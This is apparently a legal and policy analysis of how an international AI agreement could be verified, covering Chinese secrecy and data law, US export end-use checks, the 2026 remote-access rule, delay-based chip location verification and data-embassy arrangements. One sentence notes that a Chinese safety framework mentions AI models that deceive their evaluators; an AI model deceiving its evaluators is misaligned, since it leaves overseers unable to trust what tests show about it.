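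The final text of Article 36 has been in force since September 2021. Sidley's lawyers warned about an earlier draft, which already required approval and deferred to any treaty that covered the matter. A company that ignores the article can be fined up to 5 million yuan, about $700,000, and lose its licence to operate. An AI inspectorate might not count as a law-enforcement body, particularly if it only measured compliance and could not punish anyone, but a careful Chinese company would ask for approval anyway.

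The State Secrets Law covers science and technology as well as defence, so officials could classify a training method or the size of a military cluster. The Standing Committee's 2024 revision also protects "work secrets", which are not classified but could do harm if disclosed. Supplying state secrets to a foreign body without permission can bring life imprisonment. An engineer would therefore want advance written confirmation of what inspectors were entitled to hear.

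Foreign businesses worry most about the Counter-Espionage Law, because a 2023 revision extended it from state secrets to any documents or data related to national security and interests, without defining those interests. In March 2023, shortly before the Standing Committee adopted the revision, police raided the Beijing office of Mintz, an American firm that investigates companies for clients, and detained five Chinese employees. The raid suggests that a private auditor with only the owner's consent would be taking a serious risk. A government-approved inspector is in a much stronger position, but the agreement should still specify that authorised inspection is not espionage.

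None of these statutes absolutely bans foreign inspection of AI. In the United States, an owner can invoke the Fourth Amendment against Congress and the President, and officials cannot waive it on the owner's behalf. Chinese law leaves most of the decision to the state. China's constitution protects lawful private property, but Chinese courts cannot strike down a statute for violating it. If the leadership approved an inspection, Alibaba or Tencent would have little chance of blocking it.

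The drawback is that the leadership can withdraw its approval. Refusing access promised in a ratified treaty would put China in breach of international law, but refusing it under the unpublished audit protocol might not. In either case, a Chinese court would be unlikely to help an American inspector denied entry to a data centre in Guizhou.

### What Chinese regulators can already inspect

The CSRC could obtain the audit papers because it already had power over the firms. Article 170 of the Securities Law lets it carry out on-site inspections of companies that issue securities and the firms that serve them, and demand documents (*Securities Law of the People's Republic of China*, translation in China Daily, 2019). An AI agreement could work similarly, with Chinese officials collecting evidence for foreign inspectors to examine.

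China's AI regulators have some of the necessary powers. Under the 2023 measures on generative AI, they can inspect training data and algorithms, and a provider must explain where its data came from and how workers labelled it. The analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express in September 2026 that these duties apply to companies offering an AI service to the public in mainland China. Regulators can review how such a company trained its model, but the measures do not cover models kept for internal research, and an agreement on dangerous training runs would largely target unreleased models.

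Zhao also pointed out that no outside evaluator has a right to stay inside a Chinese lab while the lab develops a model. A national AI safety framework recommends that developers check safety during training and mentions models that deceive their evaluators, but it is guidance and creates no such right.

China's state security officers have wider powers. In a counter-espionage case, they can examine any company's electronic equipment with approval from a senior officer of their own service, without asking a court. They could presumably get into almost any data centre. But a foreign government would have little reason to trust evidence that China's intelligence service had collected alone, and China would be reluctant to describe the service's methods. A new regulation giving a civilian agency the power to meter chips and inspect unreleased models would be more useful, and the State Council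 could issue one without a vote in the National People's Congress.

### Weapons inspectors in China

China long refused to allow audit inspections, but it has accepted weapons inspectors. It opened some nuclear plants voluntarily and has received hundreds of inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The State Council issued regulations on the relevant chemicals in December 1995, a year before the Standing Committee approved ratification, so Chinese companies had reporting duties before the first inspectors arrived. The United States did not pass its own legislation until after the Convention had taken effect.

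Most of the inspections have been at industrial plants that China declared, and none has been a challenge inspection. This is good evidence that China will accept routine visits under a ratified treaty that binds its rivals equally, but it is little help in predicting how China would respond to an American accusation.

In 1993, American intelligence believed that a Chinese freighter, the Yinhe, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. After weeks of dispute, China agreed to a search in the Saudi port of Dammam. Saudi and Chinese officials searched the ship, with American experts present as advisers to the Saudis, and found none of the suspected chemicals. China demanded an apology but did not get one. As it later did in Hong Kong, China agreed to scrutiny that the United States wanted, on condition that it took place away from the mainland and that Americans were not formally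 in charge.

Foreign officials have also worked inside China for years to clean up chemical weapons that Japan's army left there in 1945. The largest burial site, at Haerbaling in northeastern Jilin province, held an estimated 300,000 to 400,000 chemical munitions. The Chemical Weapons Convention makes Japan responsible for destroying them. Under a 1999 memorandum, Japan supplies the money, experts and equipment, and China provides assistance and requires the work to follow Chinese law. International inspectors check the destruction, which began at Haerbaling in 2014 and has missed several deadlines.

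The project shows that China can host a former enemy's staff and machinery at a sensitive site for more than a decade. But it was unusually easy to accept politically, because the visitors were removing a danger to Chinese villagers and Japan was paying. An American team measuring China's computing power would bring no such obvious benefit.

### A visit to a Chinese data centre

Suppose the United States and China agreed to let a small team visit a private AI data centre near Shanghai, count its chips and read a month of power and network logs. They would first have to decide on the form of the agreement. A standing right of access that overrode Article 36 would almost certainly require ratification by the Standing Committee, but a single visit approved by the relevant ministries might not.

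The team would need visas and, ideally, immunity. China's 1986 regulations on diplomatic privileges leave the status of visiting international officials largely to the treaties it has signed, so inspectors without a treaty would depend on whatever assurances they could get. Official status would not guarantee access to companies either. In July 2026, members of an American congressional commission travelled to Beijing, Shanghai and Hangzhou but failed to get meetings with some leading technology companies, according to *The Uninvited Inspectors* (Wang, 2026), an article in Chinese state media.

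Before the team arrived, secrecy officials would probably review the site and decide which rooms, customers and documents to exclude. The agreement would have to limit this review, or the host could classify whatever it wanted to hide. It could follow the audit protocol, under which inspectors choose what to inspect without consultation, and officials may restrict copying but not viewing. However, restricting copying may not protect the secrets in a network log, because anyone who reads the log could learn them.

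Reading the logs on site would raise the fewest problems under data law. Taking them to Washington would require approval under Article 36 if China treated the inspectors as law enforcement. It might also require a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Personal data would need separate treatment. The logs might go to Hong Kong instead, as the audit papers did, but mainland rules on exporting data apply to transfers there too.

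Equipment is likely to be the most difficult item. China might accept a power meter it had tested, but a foreign network tap that sent encrypted reports abroad could need import and security approvals, and the Counter-Espionage Law bans the unlawful possession of specialised spying devices. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in 2025 over suspected tracking features in its chips, so it would probably scrutinise any device designed to monitor them. Shih and colleagues, who include Chinese scholars, discuss developing verification tools that both countries trust, which would at least let Chinese engineers examine a device before anyone asked permission to install it.

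The audit inspectors never needed such a device, because accounting firms document their own work and keep the papers for years. China had also spent months arranging access to existing documents before the inspectors arrived. It could probably waive the legal obstacles to a data centre visit just as quickly if its leaders wanted to, but continuous monitoring would require it to keep renewing approvals or write a permanent exception into its law.

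## American export checks and location-reporting chips abroad

The United States got its audit inspectors into Hong Kong by threatening to close American stock exchanges to Chinese companies. It has similar leverage over foreign companies that want American technology, and uses that leverage to send officials into factories, laboratories and data centres in countries that have signed no inspection treaty with the United States. American companies design most of the world's advanced AI chips, so these export checks already cover much of the equipment that an AI agreement would need to monitor.

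### How an end-use check works

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security controls exports of goods with both civilian and military uses. The department's *U.S. Export Controls*, a guide for companies trading with China, describes two kinds of end-use check. In a pre-licence check, officials visit the buyer before the goods leave, to find out whether it is a genuine business with a plausible use for them. In a post-shipment verification, they confirm that the goods arrived and that the buyer is using them as promised. The Bureau can also check shipments that needed no licence.

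Under the Lotus rule the visiting official has no power to search, so the buyer can refuse entry. The Bureau in Washington may later scrutinise the company's licence applications more closely, or put it on the Unverified List. Suppliers then cannot use licence exceptions, and before shipping goods that need no licence they must get the company to sign a statement agreeing, among other things, to cooperate with end-use checks. Suppliers to a company on the harsher Entity List generally need a licence even for ordinary goods, and the Bureau often refuses to grant one.

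A host state that has not agreed to admit American officials breaks no commitment by refusing them. The United States decides only who may receive its goods. Trade law is the main complication, because World Trade Organization (WTO) rules restrict export bans, with an exception for a country's essential security interests. When China challenged the American chip controls at the WTO in December 2022, the United States replied that the WTO was not the place to discuss national security.

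### China's terms for a visit

China agreed in June 1998 to visits to check on exported high-performance computers. A House select committee complained the following year that the terms were inadequate. China treated American requests as non-binding, insisted that one of its ministries carry out the visit, and ruled out visits more than six months after the export.

In April 2004 the Commerce Department and China's commerce ministry exchanged letters setting out procedures for end-use visits covering a wider range of goods. This End-Use Visit Understanding is not a treaty and gives the United States no enforceable right of entry. The ministry must agree to each visit, arranges it and sends its own officials along.

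These terms protect Chinese sovereignty well but do little to keep the check reliable. The ministry can put off a visit indefinitely without refusing it, and the company has time to prepare. A company that had passed its servers on to someone else could borrow replacements for the visit. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that in March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China. Prosecutors alleged that dummy servers had helped to deceive auditors.

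A company's consent to inspection does not remove the need for agreement between governments. Under the Commerce Department's validated end-user programme, a trusted Chinese buyer can receive specified goods without a separate licence for each shipment if it agrees to on-site reviews. In 2008 the Government Accountability Office found that the United States and China had not yet agreed on how to conduct these reviews.

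### Sixty days, then sixty more

In February 2022 the Bureau put 33 Chinese organisations on the Unverified List because it could not check them. Two belonged to WuXi Biologics, which develops and makes drugs for other companies. WuXi's shares fell by more than a fifth, although no one had accused the company of diverting anything and it said the pandemic had prevented a visit.

On 7 October 2022, the day it announced broad controls on chip exports to China, the Bureau turned this practice into a policy with deadlines. If a host government has prevented a check for 60 days after the request, the Bureau starts the process of putting the company on the Unverified List, even if the company was willing to be checked. After another 60 days without a check, it starts the process of moving the company to the Entity List.

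By mid-December, the Chinese authorities had allowed enough checks for the Bureau to take 25 Chinese organisations off the Unverified List. China had kept most of its pandemic restrictions until early that month, so the new deadlines probably explain more of the change than the end of the pandemic. Russia kept refusing checks, and the Bureau moved nine Russian organisations to the Entity List. Those organisations had less to lose, because the United States had already cut off most high-technology exports to Russia after the invasion of Ukraine.

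The policy penalizes companies for decisions they do not control. It works because a company about to lose its American suppliers will lobby its own government vigorously. China has since adopted a similar tool. Under dual-use export regulations in force since December 2024, its commerce ministry can put foreign buyers on a watch list if they don't cooperate with Chinese checks.

The threat to withhold chips gives the United States less leverage as the trade shrinks, and none over a Chinese AI company that it already refuses to supply. The journalist Eastland reported in December 2026 that Nvidia had told investors to expect no revenue from China and had stopped selling its H200 there, although less advanced chips still brought in $2.4 billion from the region in the three months to October. End-use checks also do not cover chips that China designs and makes for itself, which any agreement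 to cap AI training would have to count.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

A Chinese company that could not buy the best American chips could still rent time on them in a data centre in Malaysia or Singapore. No chip entered China, so an official making an end-use check would have found every server where it was supposed to be.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule aimed at this arrangement, took effect on 19 November 2026, though the public can comment until 19 January 2027. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million units of total processing performance to certain customers. Those customers are companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or in any of 22 countries under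 an American arms embargo, including China.

Total processing performance measures a chip's speed. It is twice the chip's peak rate of multiply-and-add operations, in trillions per second, times the number of bits in the values it multiplies. An H100 scores 15,832, so it takes 758 of them to pass the threshold (758 × 15,832 = 12,000,656), or 334 of the newer B200s, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The H100 count is about 47 times the 16-chip limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. Only computing power available to the restricted customers counts towards the threshold, but capacity is added up across linked data centres, so an operator cannot stay under it by splitting a customer's work between two sites.

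The rule puts several duties on foreign operators:

- An operator already serving restricted customers above the threshold must get an American licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions".
- An operator that wants to start doing so must get a licence first, even if its chips arrived lawfully and it had no part in importing them.
- Operators have to show their suppliers how they screen customers, including who directly or indirectly owns or controls each one.

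If a data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, the supplier must presume that it serves restricted customers above the threshold, unless the supplier can resolve the doubt before shipping. Suppliers shipping without a licence must also warn recipients that a later change of use may need one (National Law Review, 2026). Intermediaries also count, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) gives the example of a customer from an unrestricted country that trains models for a Chinese company. Systems that only recommend products or content are excluded, provided that somebody reports the arrangement to the Bureau.

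A separate part of the rule requires a licence for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau sees a high risk of diversion. Recipients with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. (The United Arab Emirates has its own requirement, with an exception for approved companies.)

The legal basis is not entirely secure. When a Malaysian operator takes on a large Chinese customer, no goods move, but the Bureau treats the change of use as a "transfer (in-country)", its regulations' term for passing goods on within a foreign country. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Bureau used to advise that selling computing capacity was not subject to its regulations. The Bureau had also backed a bill, never enacted, that would have given it authority over remote access.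 It now maintains that a 2023 provision already covered some of these rentals, and has told companies that broke it to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls such assertions contestable. Congress may settle part of the argument, because the defence bill now before it would restrict remote access.

Other governments may also object that the United States is regulating conduct on their soil. In 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment based on American technology for a Soviet gas pipeline. The European Community protested that goods and technology have no nationality, and that their American origin gave Washington no jurisdiction over the people who held them abroad. A Dutch court ordered an American company's Dutch subsidiary to deliver its goods anyway, and Reagan lifted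 the restrictions that November. Governments that want Nvidia's chips in 2026 are in a weaker position to resist. European manufacturers could build most of a pipeline themselves, whereas Malaysia, for example, has no company that can make Nvidia's B200 chip.

### Paperwork in place of visits

The Bureau's summary of the rule and the law firms' accounts of it describe duties concerning licences, records, notices and reports. They don't mention a new right for American officials to enter a data centre, or a duty on operators to admit an outside auditor. An earlier plan, which Tom's Hardware reported in March 2026, might have required buyers of 200,000 or more of Nvidia's GB300 chips to accept on-site inspections.

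Ordinary end-use checks remain possible, because the chips stay subject to American export regulations wherever they are. The Bureau could also attach access terms to a licence. But a visiting official could count the servers without learning who was using them. The operator supplies the customer records, and it has a commercial reason not to look too closely at who owns a good customer. A Chinese company renting through a shell company in a third country would be hard to spot from either the visit or the records.

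The Bureau's leverage over host governments is more explicit than it was in 2022. When it reviews licences for the five named countries, it considers how well each government controls exports and cooperates with American enforcement. A government that blocked end-use checks would presumably be judged uncooperative, which could make licences harder to get for every data centre on its territory. Under the rule, countries that tolerate evasion also risk import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower standing in the export-control system. Malaysia had already acted to protect itself by requiring companies, from July 2025, to give its authorities 30 days' notice before exporting or transshipping advanced American AI chips.

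### How a chip can show where it is

Location verification would let officials find out about a diverted chip without waiting for a visit. The leading method uses delay, and Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the procedure. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a message over the internet. The chip answers with a cryptographic proof of its identity, and the server measures how long the exchange took. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a maximum distance:

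maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Suppose a chip is meant to be in Johor, at the southern tip of Malaysia, and a server across the strait in Singapore gets a reply from it 2 milliseconds after sending a request. Light in optical fibre travels roughly 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the signal has to go both ways, so the chip can be no more than 200 kilometres away. Even if the signal travelled through empty space, where light is about 50% faster, the limit would be 300 kilometres. The chip therefore cannot be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, because a round trip through fibre would take at least 26 milliseconds.

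A slow reply proves much less. If the answer takes 30 milliseconds, the chip might be in China, the network might be congested, or the message might have taken an indirect route. The time the chip spends computing its answer also adds to the delay, and each extra millisecond adds 100 kilometres to the radius within which the chip could be. An operator with a lawful chip has good reason to answer quickly, but a chip that is switched off or disconnected from the internet cannot answer, and officials would have to decide whether a missing reply justifies a visit.

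Satellite navigation would be more precise, but its signals are too weak to get through a data centre's walls and are fairly easy to fake. A smuggler cannot fake a short delay by relaying messages to China, because the relay only adds time. To fake one, the smuggler would need to extract the chip's secret key and load it into a computer near the landmark server, so that the computer could answer in the chip's place.

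The delay method can locate a chip to within about 20 miles at best, according to an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reported in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is precise enough to distinguish Malaysia from China but not Johor Bahru from Singapore, so officials might need another way to find out which government to ask for permission to visit.

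Researchers have demonstrated the method on H100s. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, estimated in 2025 that worldwide coverage would take 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 each a year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Stationing inspectors would cost far more. Because the delay does not show what a chip is computing or for whom, the method is more acceptable to owners but much less useful for checking a limit on training.

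### From an optional tool to a condition of sale

Nvidia introduced a monitoring tool called Fleet Intelligence in 2025. A read-only, open-source program on the customer's servers collects readings from the chips and sends them to a cloud service that Nvidia runs, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). The tool also uses communication delays to check whether chips are where they should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). It covers more than 100,000 chips.

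On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool, but gave no starting date. Operators could use the results to satisfy the Bureau's audits. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia will also keep sending its own staff to customers' sites to confirm that the chips are still there. One American reseller with a hub in Malaysia told Martin that it would adopt the tool if that helped its customers get approval to buy chips.

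The Chip Security Act would legally require some form of monitoring. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the main provisions of the committee's version. That version would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips sent abroad, so that officials could reliably tell whether anyone had diverted them. The May 2025 version allowed 180 days.

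The Commerce Department would choose the mechanism, which could be a tracking signal, company attestations, or "periodic on-site audits or inventories". Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, sensibly objects to the word "periodic", because a smuggler who knows roughly when auditors are coming can arrange for the chips to be there. An audit abroad would still need the host state's permission. The act would also require manufacturers to report credible information about diversion.

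Whether the technology is ready has been disputed. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the act, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately been confident the company could track its chips. They never put this in writing. Nvidia's November announcement is better evidence of readiness than either statement, at least for chips whose owners cooperate.

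As of 5 December 2026, the act is not law. House and Senate leaders have agreed to attach it to the final annual defence bill, and on 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed for this. Eastland's sources said the bill had changed little in the negotiations. Congress has not released the final text, both houses still have to pass it, and the President has to sign it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the act will probably become law, but its final wording on audits and deadlines could differ from the committee's version.

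### Beijing summons Nvidia

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia's representatives to explain suspected "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip the company had designed for the Chinese market. The United States had agreed two weeks earlier to let sales resume. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips, and claimed American experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology was mature. It told Nvidia to submit an explanation and supporting documents.

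The regulator cited the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. The Cybersecurity Law fits best because it bars suppliers from installing malicious programs and requires them to tell users and get their consent if a product collects user information. The Data Security Law could apply if the chip's readings revealed something about Chinese computing that affected national security. The Personal Information Protection Law seems a weak basis for objecting to a location check, because a server's location rarely reveals anything about an individual.

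Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. On 5 August its chief security officer, David Reber, added that they had no kill switches or spyware, and argued that building in such features would be a gift to hackers. He cited the Clipper chip, an American encryption device of the 1990s that was designed to let the government listen in. Researchers found serious flaws in it. Reber rejected the comparison with the feature that finds a lost phone, because that is optional software that the user controls.

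That was a fair answer in 2025. It has become harder to give since Nvidia decided to require foreign neoclouds to use Fleet Intelligence, which they can presumably avoid only by no longer buying its chips. The tool is still not a backdoor, since the customer installs it and can read its code, and nobody can use it to turn the chips off. But a regulator worried about American tracking can now cite Nvidia's requirement as well as the speeches of American senators.

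The regulator published no proof of a backdoor. Within weeks, Chinese officials were reportedly urging companies to avoid the H20. Like the exporter, a host state can therefore set conditions on the trade, by refusing to buy a product that comes with monitoring.

### Does a reporting chip need the host state's consent?

There is a good argument that location reporting by exported chips does not violate the host state's territory. The Lotus rule covers only official power, and a cloud company in Johor that sends readings to its supplier is performing a contract. Cars, phones and aircraft engines routinely send data to their makers across borders, and governments do not generally treat each message as a violation of their territory. A landmark server's signal is ordinary internet traffic, which the chip's owner chooses to answer. If the host state objects, it can ban the software or block the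 signal.

The argument is less convincing when a government orders the reporting and receives the results. The Chip Security Act would require suppliers to monitor chips in order to detect breaches of American law. The International Law Commission's articles attribute a company's conduct to a state if the company acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. Nvidia would then be collecting evidence in Malaysia for the Commerce Department, and an American official doing the same thing in person would clearly need Malaysia's consent. Shurson's view that an order to produce data is itself an exercise of enforcement power supports requiring consent here too, although Shurson was considering orders from criminal investigators.

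However, a general legal duty does not usually turn a company into an arm of the state. Banks in many countries must by law report suspicious payments, yet they remain private businesses. The United States would also be enforcing the duty at home, by refusing to let unmonitored chips leave. A location check that the buyer knows about and has accepted probably does not violate the host country's sovereignty, even if American law requires the check. The case for requiring the host country's consent is much stronger if American officials can query a particular chip whenever they like.

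Reuters reported in August 2025 that American authorities had secretly placed location trackers in some shipments of AI servers that they thought likely to reach China. American law allowed officials to place the devices before export, but neither the buyer nor the receiving country had agreed to them. States disagree about how far international law forbids such secret monitoring. Britain holds that international law has no separate rule against violating sovereignty through remote cyber operations, while France has maintained that an unauthorised intrusion into its computer systems may breach its sovereignty. Peacetime spying is not clearly unlawful in itself under international law, though almost every country punishes it under domestic law.

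The host country's own law matters more to an operator than the debate about sovereignty, because it can make the reporting a crime even where international law requires no consent. Chinese data and secrecy law might do so for readings from a sensitive cluster. In Switzerland, Article 271 could conceivably apply to an employee who gathered evidence for an American agency, though running a supplier's software is very different from performing an official act. An operator that could not comply with both American and local law would have to give up either its chips or its licence to do business.

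Remote control raises a different legal issue from location reporting. If a foreign government could switch off chips in a Malaysian data centre, it would exercise physical power over property on Malaysian territory, and a contract with the owner would not amount to Malaysia's consent. Neither the Chip Security Act nor delay-based location verification requires a kill switch, but Scher and colleagues contemplate one in their draft.

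In an AI agreement, the host state's explicit consent would be useful even if it were not legally required. Verifying a chip's location by signal delay works only if the chip can respond, and the host state controls the network that carries the response. A consenting host could exempt the signals from its data and secrecy laws and promise not to block them, much as parties to nuclear treaties promised not to interfere with each other's satellites. In return, it could ask to examine the software, approve each update, and receive the same readings as the foreign government.

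## Data centres run by or for a foreign state

A state can also agree to host computers that another state controls. This is nearly the opposite of inspection, because the host usually promises to keep its own police and judges out, whereas inspection lets outsiders in to see what the host has. Under an AI agreement, a neutral centre for checking both sides' training runs would need such a promise, but a state that wanted to hide a banned run could exploit one.

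### Estonia's servers in Luxembourg

"Data embassy" is the usual name for a foreign state's data or computers held in a host state under agreed immunity from the host's authorities. Estonia, which runs much of its government online, signed an agreement on 20 June 2017 to keep copies of its most important databases in Luxembourg, so that the state could keep working through a huge cyberattack or an invasion. Estonian World's *Estonia to move ahead with the "data embassy" concept* names Russia as the only country that might invade. The location of the servers is secret, according to ERR News' *Estonian government approves setting up data embassy in Luxembourg*.

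Luxembourg leases Estonia a dedicated space in a data centre, and Estonia owns the equipment inside. The agreement, printed in a Luxembourg parliamentary bill (Chambre des Députés, *Projet de loi*, 2017), makes the premises "inviolable". No Luxembourg police officer, judge, soldier or administrator may enter without approval from Estonia's authorised representative. Nobody may search or requisition the premises, or seize them to satisfy a debt. The equipment is immune from every form of legal process, and all data stored there counts as Estonian state archives, which are also inviolable. Estonia may encrypt its communications, and Luxembourg may not censor or restrict them.

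In a fire, or another emergency that endangers safety and needs immediate protective measures, Luxembourg may presume that Estonia has approved entry. The agreement does not specify who decides that there is an emergency, or require firefighters to wait for an Estonian official. Estonia and Luxembourg, as EU and NATO allies, can accept these terms, but a government that distrusted its host would worry that the host might fake an emergency to gain entry.

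The room remains Luxembourg territory. International and EU law govern the agreement, supplemented where applicable by Luxembourg law. Luxembourg can still make law that applies inside the room, but it has given up enforcing it there. It also keeps some control over how Estonia uses the room. The two governments' technical authorities must agree on the equipment, and Estonia may not use the premises for anything incompatible with the agreement's purpose, which is hosting Estonia's data and information systems. Training a large AI model would be hard to fit within that purpose. But Luxembourg has no right to go in and check, so if it suspected a breach, it would have to negotiate or take the dispute to three arbitrators, whose decision would be binding.

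Either side can end the agreement on 24 months' notice. Luxembourg must then hand over the data and equipment only to Estonia's authorised representative. If it cannot identify one, it must protect the data and equipment as it protects its own archives and release them only to a legal representative of Estonia. This clause seems intended for an occupation of Estonia, and it would leave Luxembourg to judge which of two rival governments was legitimate.

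### Why the Vienna Convention was not enough

An embassy stands on the host state's territory, and the 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations only bars the host's officials from entering without consent. Estonian World quotes a common but mistaken claim that Estonia's ordinary embassies are its sovereign territory under the convention.

That protection covers buildings used for a diplomatic mission's work, such as representing the home state, negotiating and reporting. A room of backup servers with no diplomats in it is not used for any of this work. The convention also protects a mission's archives wherever they are, so Estonia could have argued that the servers were part of its embassy's archives. But a national land register is hard to describe as an embassy's records, and nobody would have tested the argument until after a seizure.

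The two governments therefore wrote into the preamble that the convention was "not sufficient" for hosting data, and drew up their own rules in its spirit. Luxembourg's government told parliament that the centre was not legally an embassy and that the convention did not apply to it. The immunities exist only because the agreement grants them, and some are weaker than an embassy's. The emergency clause is closer to the rule for consulates in a separate 1963 convention than to the diplomatic convention, which has no exception for fires. People get no immunity, so Luxembourg's police could arrest an Estonian technician outside the server room, though they could not follow the technician into it.

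The general law of state immunity would also have left gaps in Estonia's protection. Courts usually cannot seize a foreign state's property if that state uses it for government purposes, but most countries make an exception for commercial property, and the rule does little to stop a police search. Patrick Houtsch, who ran Luxembourg's government computing centre, told Euronews (2019) that immunity was the innovative part of the arrangement. Estonia could have rented space from a commercial cloud company, but it would not have had the same guarantees.

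Luxembourg also needed authority under its own law to keep its police and courts out. According to the legislative file in the Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi 7185* (2023), its parliament approved the agreement on 14 November 2017, less than five months after the signing.

### Saudi Arabia's three kinds of hub

Saudi Arabia has considered offering such arrangements to any government or company that wants them. Its finance minister, Mohammed Al-Jadaan, announced the plan at Davos in January 2025. Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies* traces the idea to the Estonian agreement. In April the Saudi communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law for consultation. A hub would be either a standalone data centre or a physically isolated, clearly marked section of one, according to Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction*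 (2025).

The draft has three types of hub, which DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia introduces a draft Global AI Hub Law* (2025) distinguishes by who runs them and whose law applies:

| Hub | Who operates it | Foreign jurisdiction |
|---|---|---|
| Private | The foreign government alone | Broadest, since the foreign state also controls the machines |
| Extended | An authorised company, for itself or its customers | The law of the foreign state linked to the hub |
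| Virtual | A Saudi service provider | Foreign jurisdiction over the customer's data |

A Private Hub would be the closest to Estonia's arrangement. In a Virtual Hub, foreign law might formally protect the data while Saudi employees ran the servers. A customer would have to trust both the Saudi government's promise and the employees with access to the servers. If the provider refused a foreign court's order to release the data, the court would presumably need Saudi help to enforce it.

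Despite its name, Saudi Arabia's draft law contains no rules on AI itself. If another country put a Private Hub in Saudi Arabia and trained models there, that country's law would largely determine what training was allowed. An AI agreement might copy the Chemical Weapons Convention, which makes each state responsible for everything relevant on its territory. Saudi Arabia would then be answerable for training runs that it had promised not to look at. The simplest remedy would be for the AI agreement to require that every hosting deal allow its inspectors in. A country such as Luxembourg would then have to renegotiate any deal it had already signed.

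CMS's *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* notes that the draft left the Council of Ministers to choose which authority would run the scheme. In May 2026, the law firm's later guide, *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*, still listed the draft as not enacted.

### The American-backed campus in Abu Dhabi

During Donald Trump's visit to the Gulf in May 2025, the United States and the United Arab Emirates agreed to build what The Cipher Brief describes as the largest AI campus outside the United States. The planned data centres would draw 5 gigawatts, and a preliminary agreement set out plans to export about 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, according to the New Lines Institute's *U.S.-UAE AI Cooperation*.

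The campus is Emirati property, unlike Estonia's room, which belongs to a foreign state. The Emirati company G42 is building the campus's first large cluster, Stargate UAE, which OpenAI and Oracle are to operate. G42's chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed al Nahyan, the Emirates' national security adviser and the president's brother. He controls the company, according to the Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*. American influence over the campus comes mostly from the chips.

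In November 2025 the United States authorised G42 and the Saudi company Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made both approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The Middle East Institute called this mandate vague and urged the department to publish the requirements. Until they are published, outsiders cannot tell whether G42 has to admit auditors or only submit forms.

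The terms became looser after the Emirates fought alongside the United States against Iran. A rule that took effect on 10 July 2026, printed as the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), dropped the licence requirement for advanced AI chips going to three groups:

- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or contractors.
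- G42 and its cloud company Core42, until 6 April 2027.
- Eight American companies and their subsidiaries, among them Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and Amazon.

The rule does not repeat the security and reporting requirements of the previous November, and it leaves the addresses of G42 and Core42 blank. Governments usually set conditions on access in a licence, so a buyer that needs no licence is harder to bind. Separate contracts or an unpublished agreement between the governments may impose such conditions instead. Critics have a further reason to want the terms published, because Sheikh Tahnoon and others agreed in January 2025 to invest $500 million in a cryptocurrency company that the Trump family had started. The White House denies any conflict of interest.

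An American export control officer stationed in the Emirates works with local authorities to monitor trade in sensitive goods. The July rule gives that officer no right to enter the campus, so a visit would need the operator's consent and the Emirati government's permission, as end-use checks do elsewhere. The New Lines Institute suggests writing chip trackers into the two countries' rules. Nvidia's new tracking requirement for foreign cloud companies might achieve part of that without a treaty.

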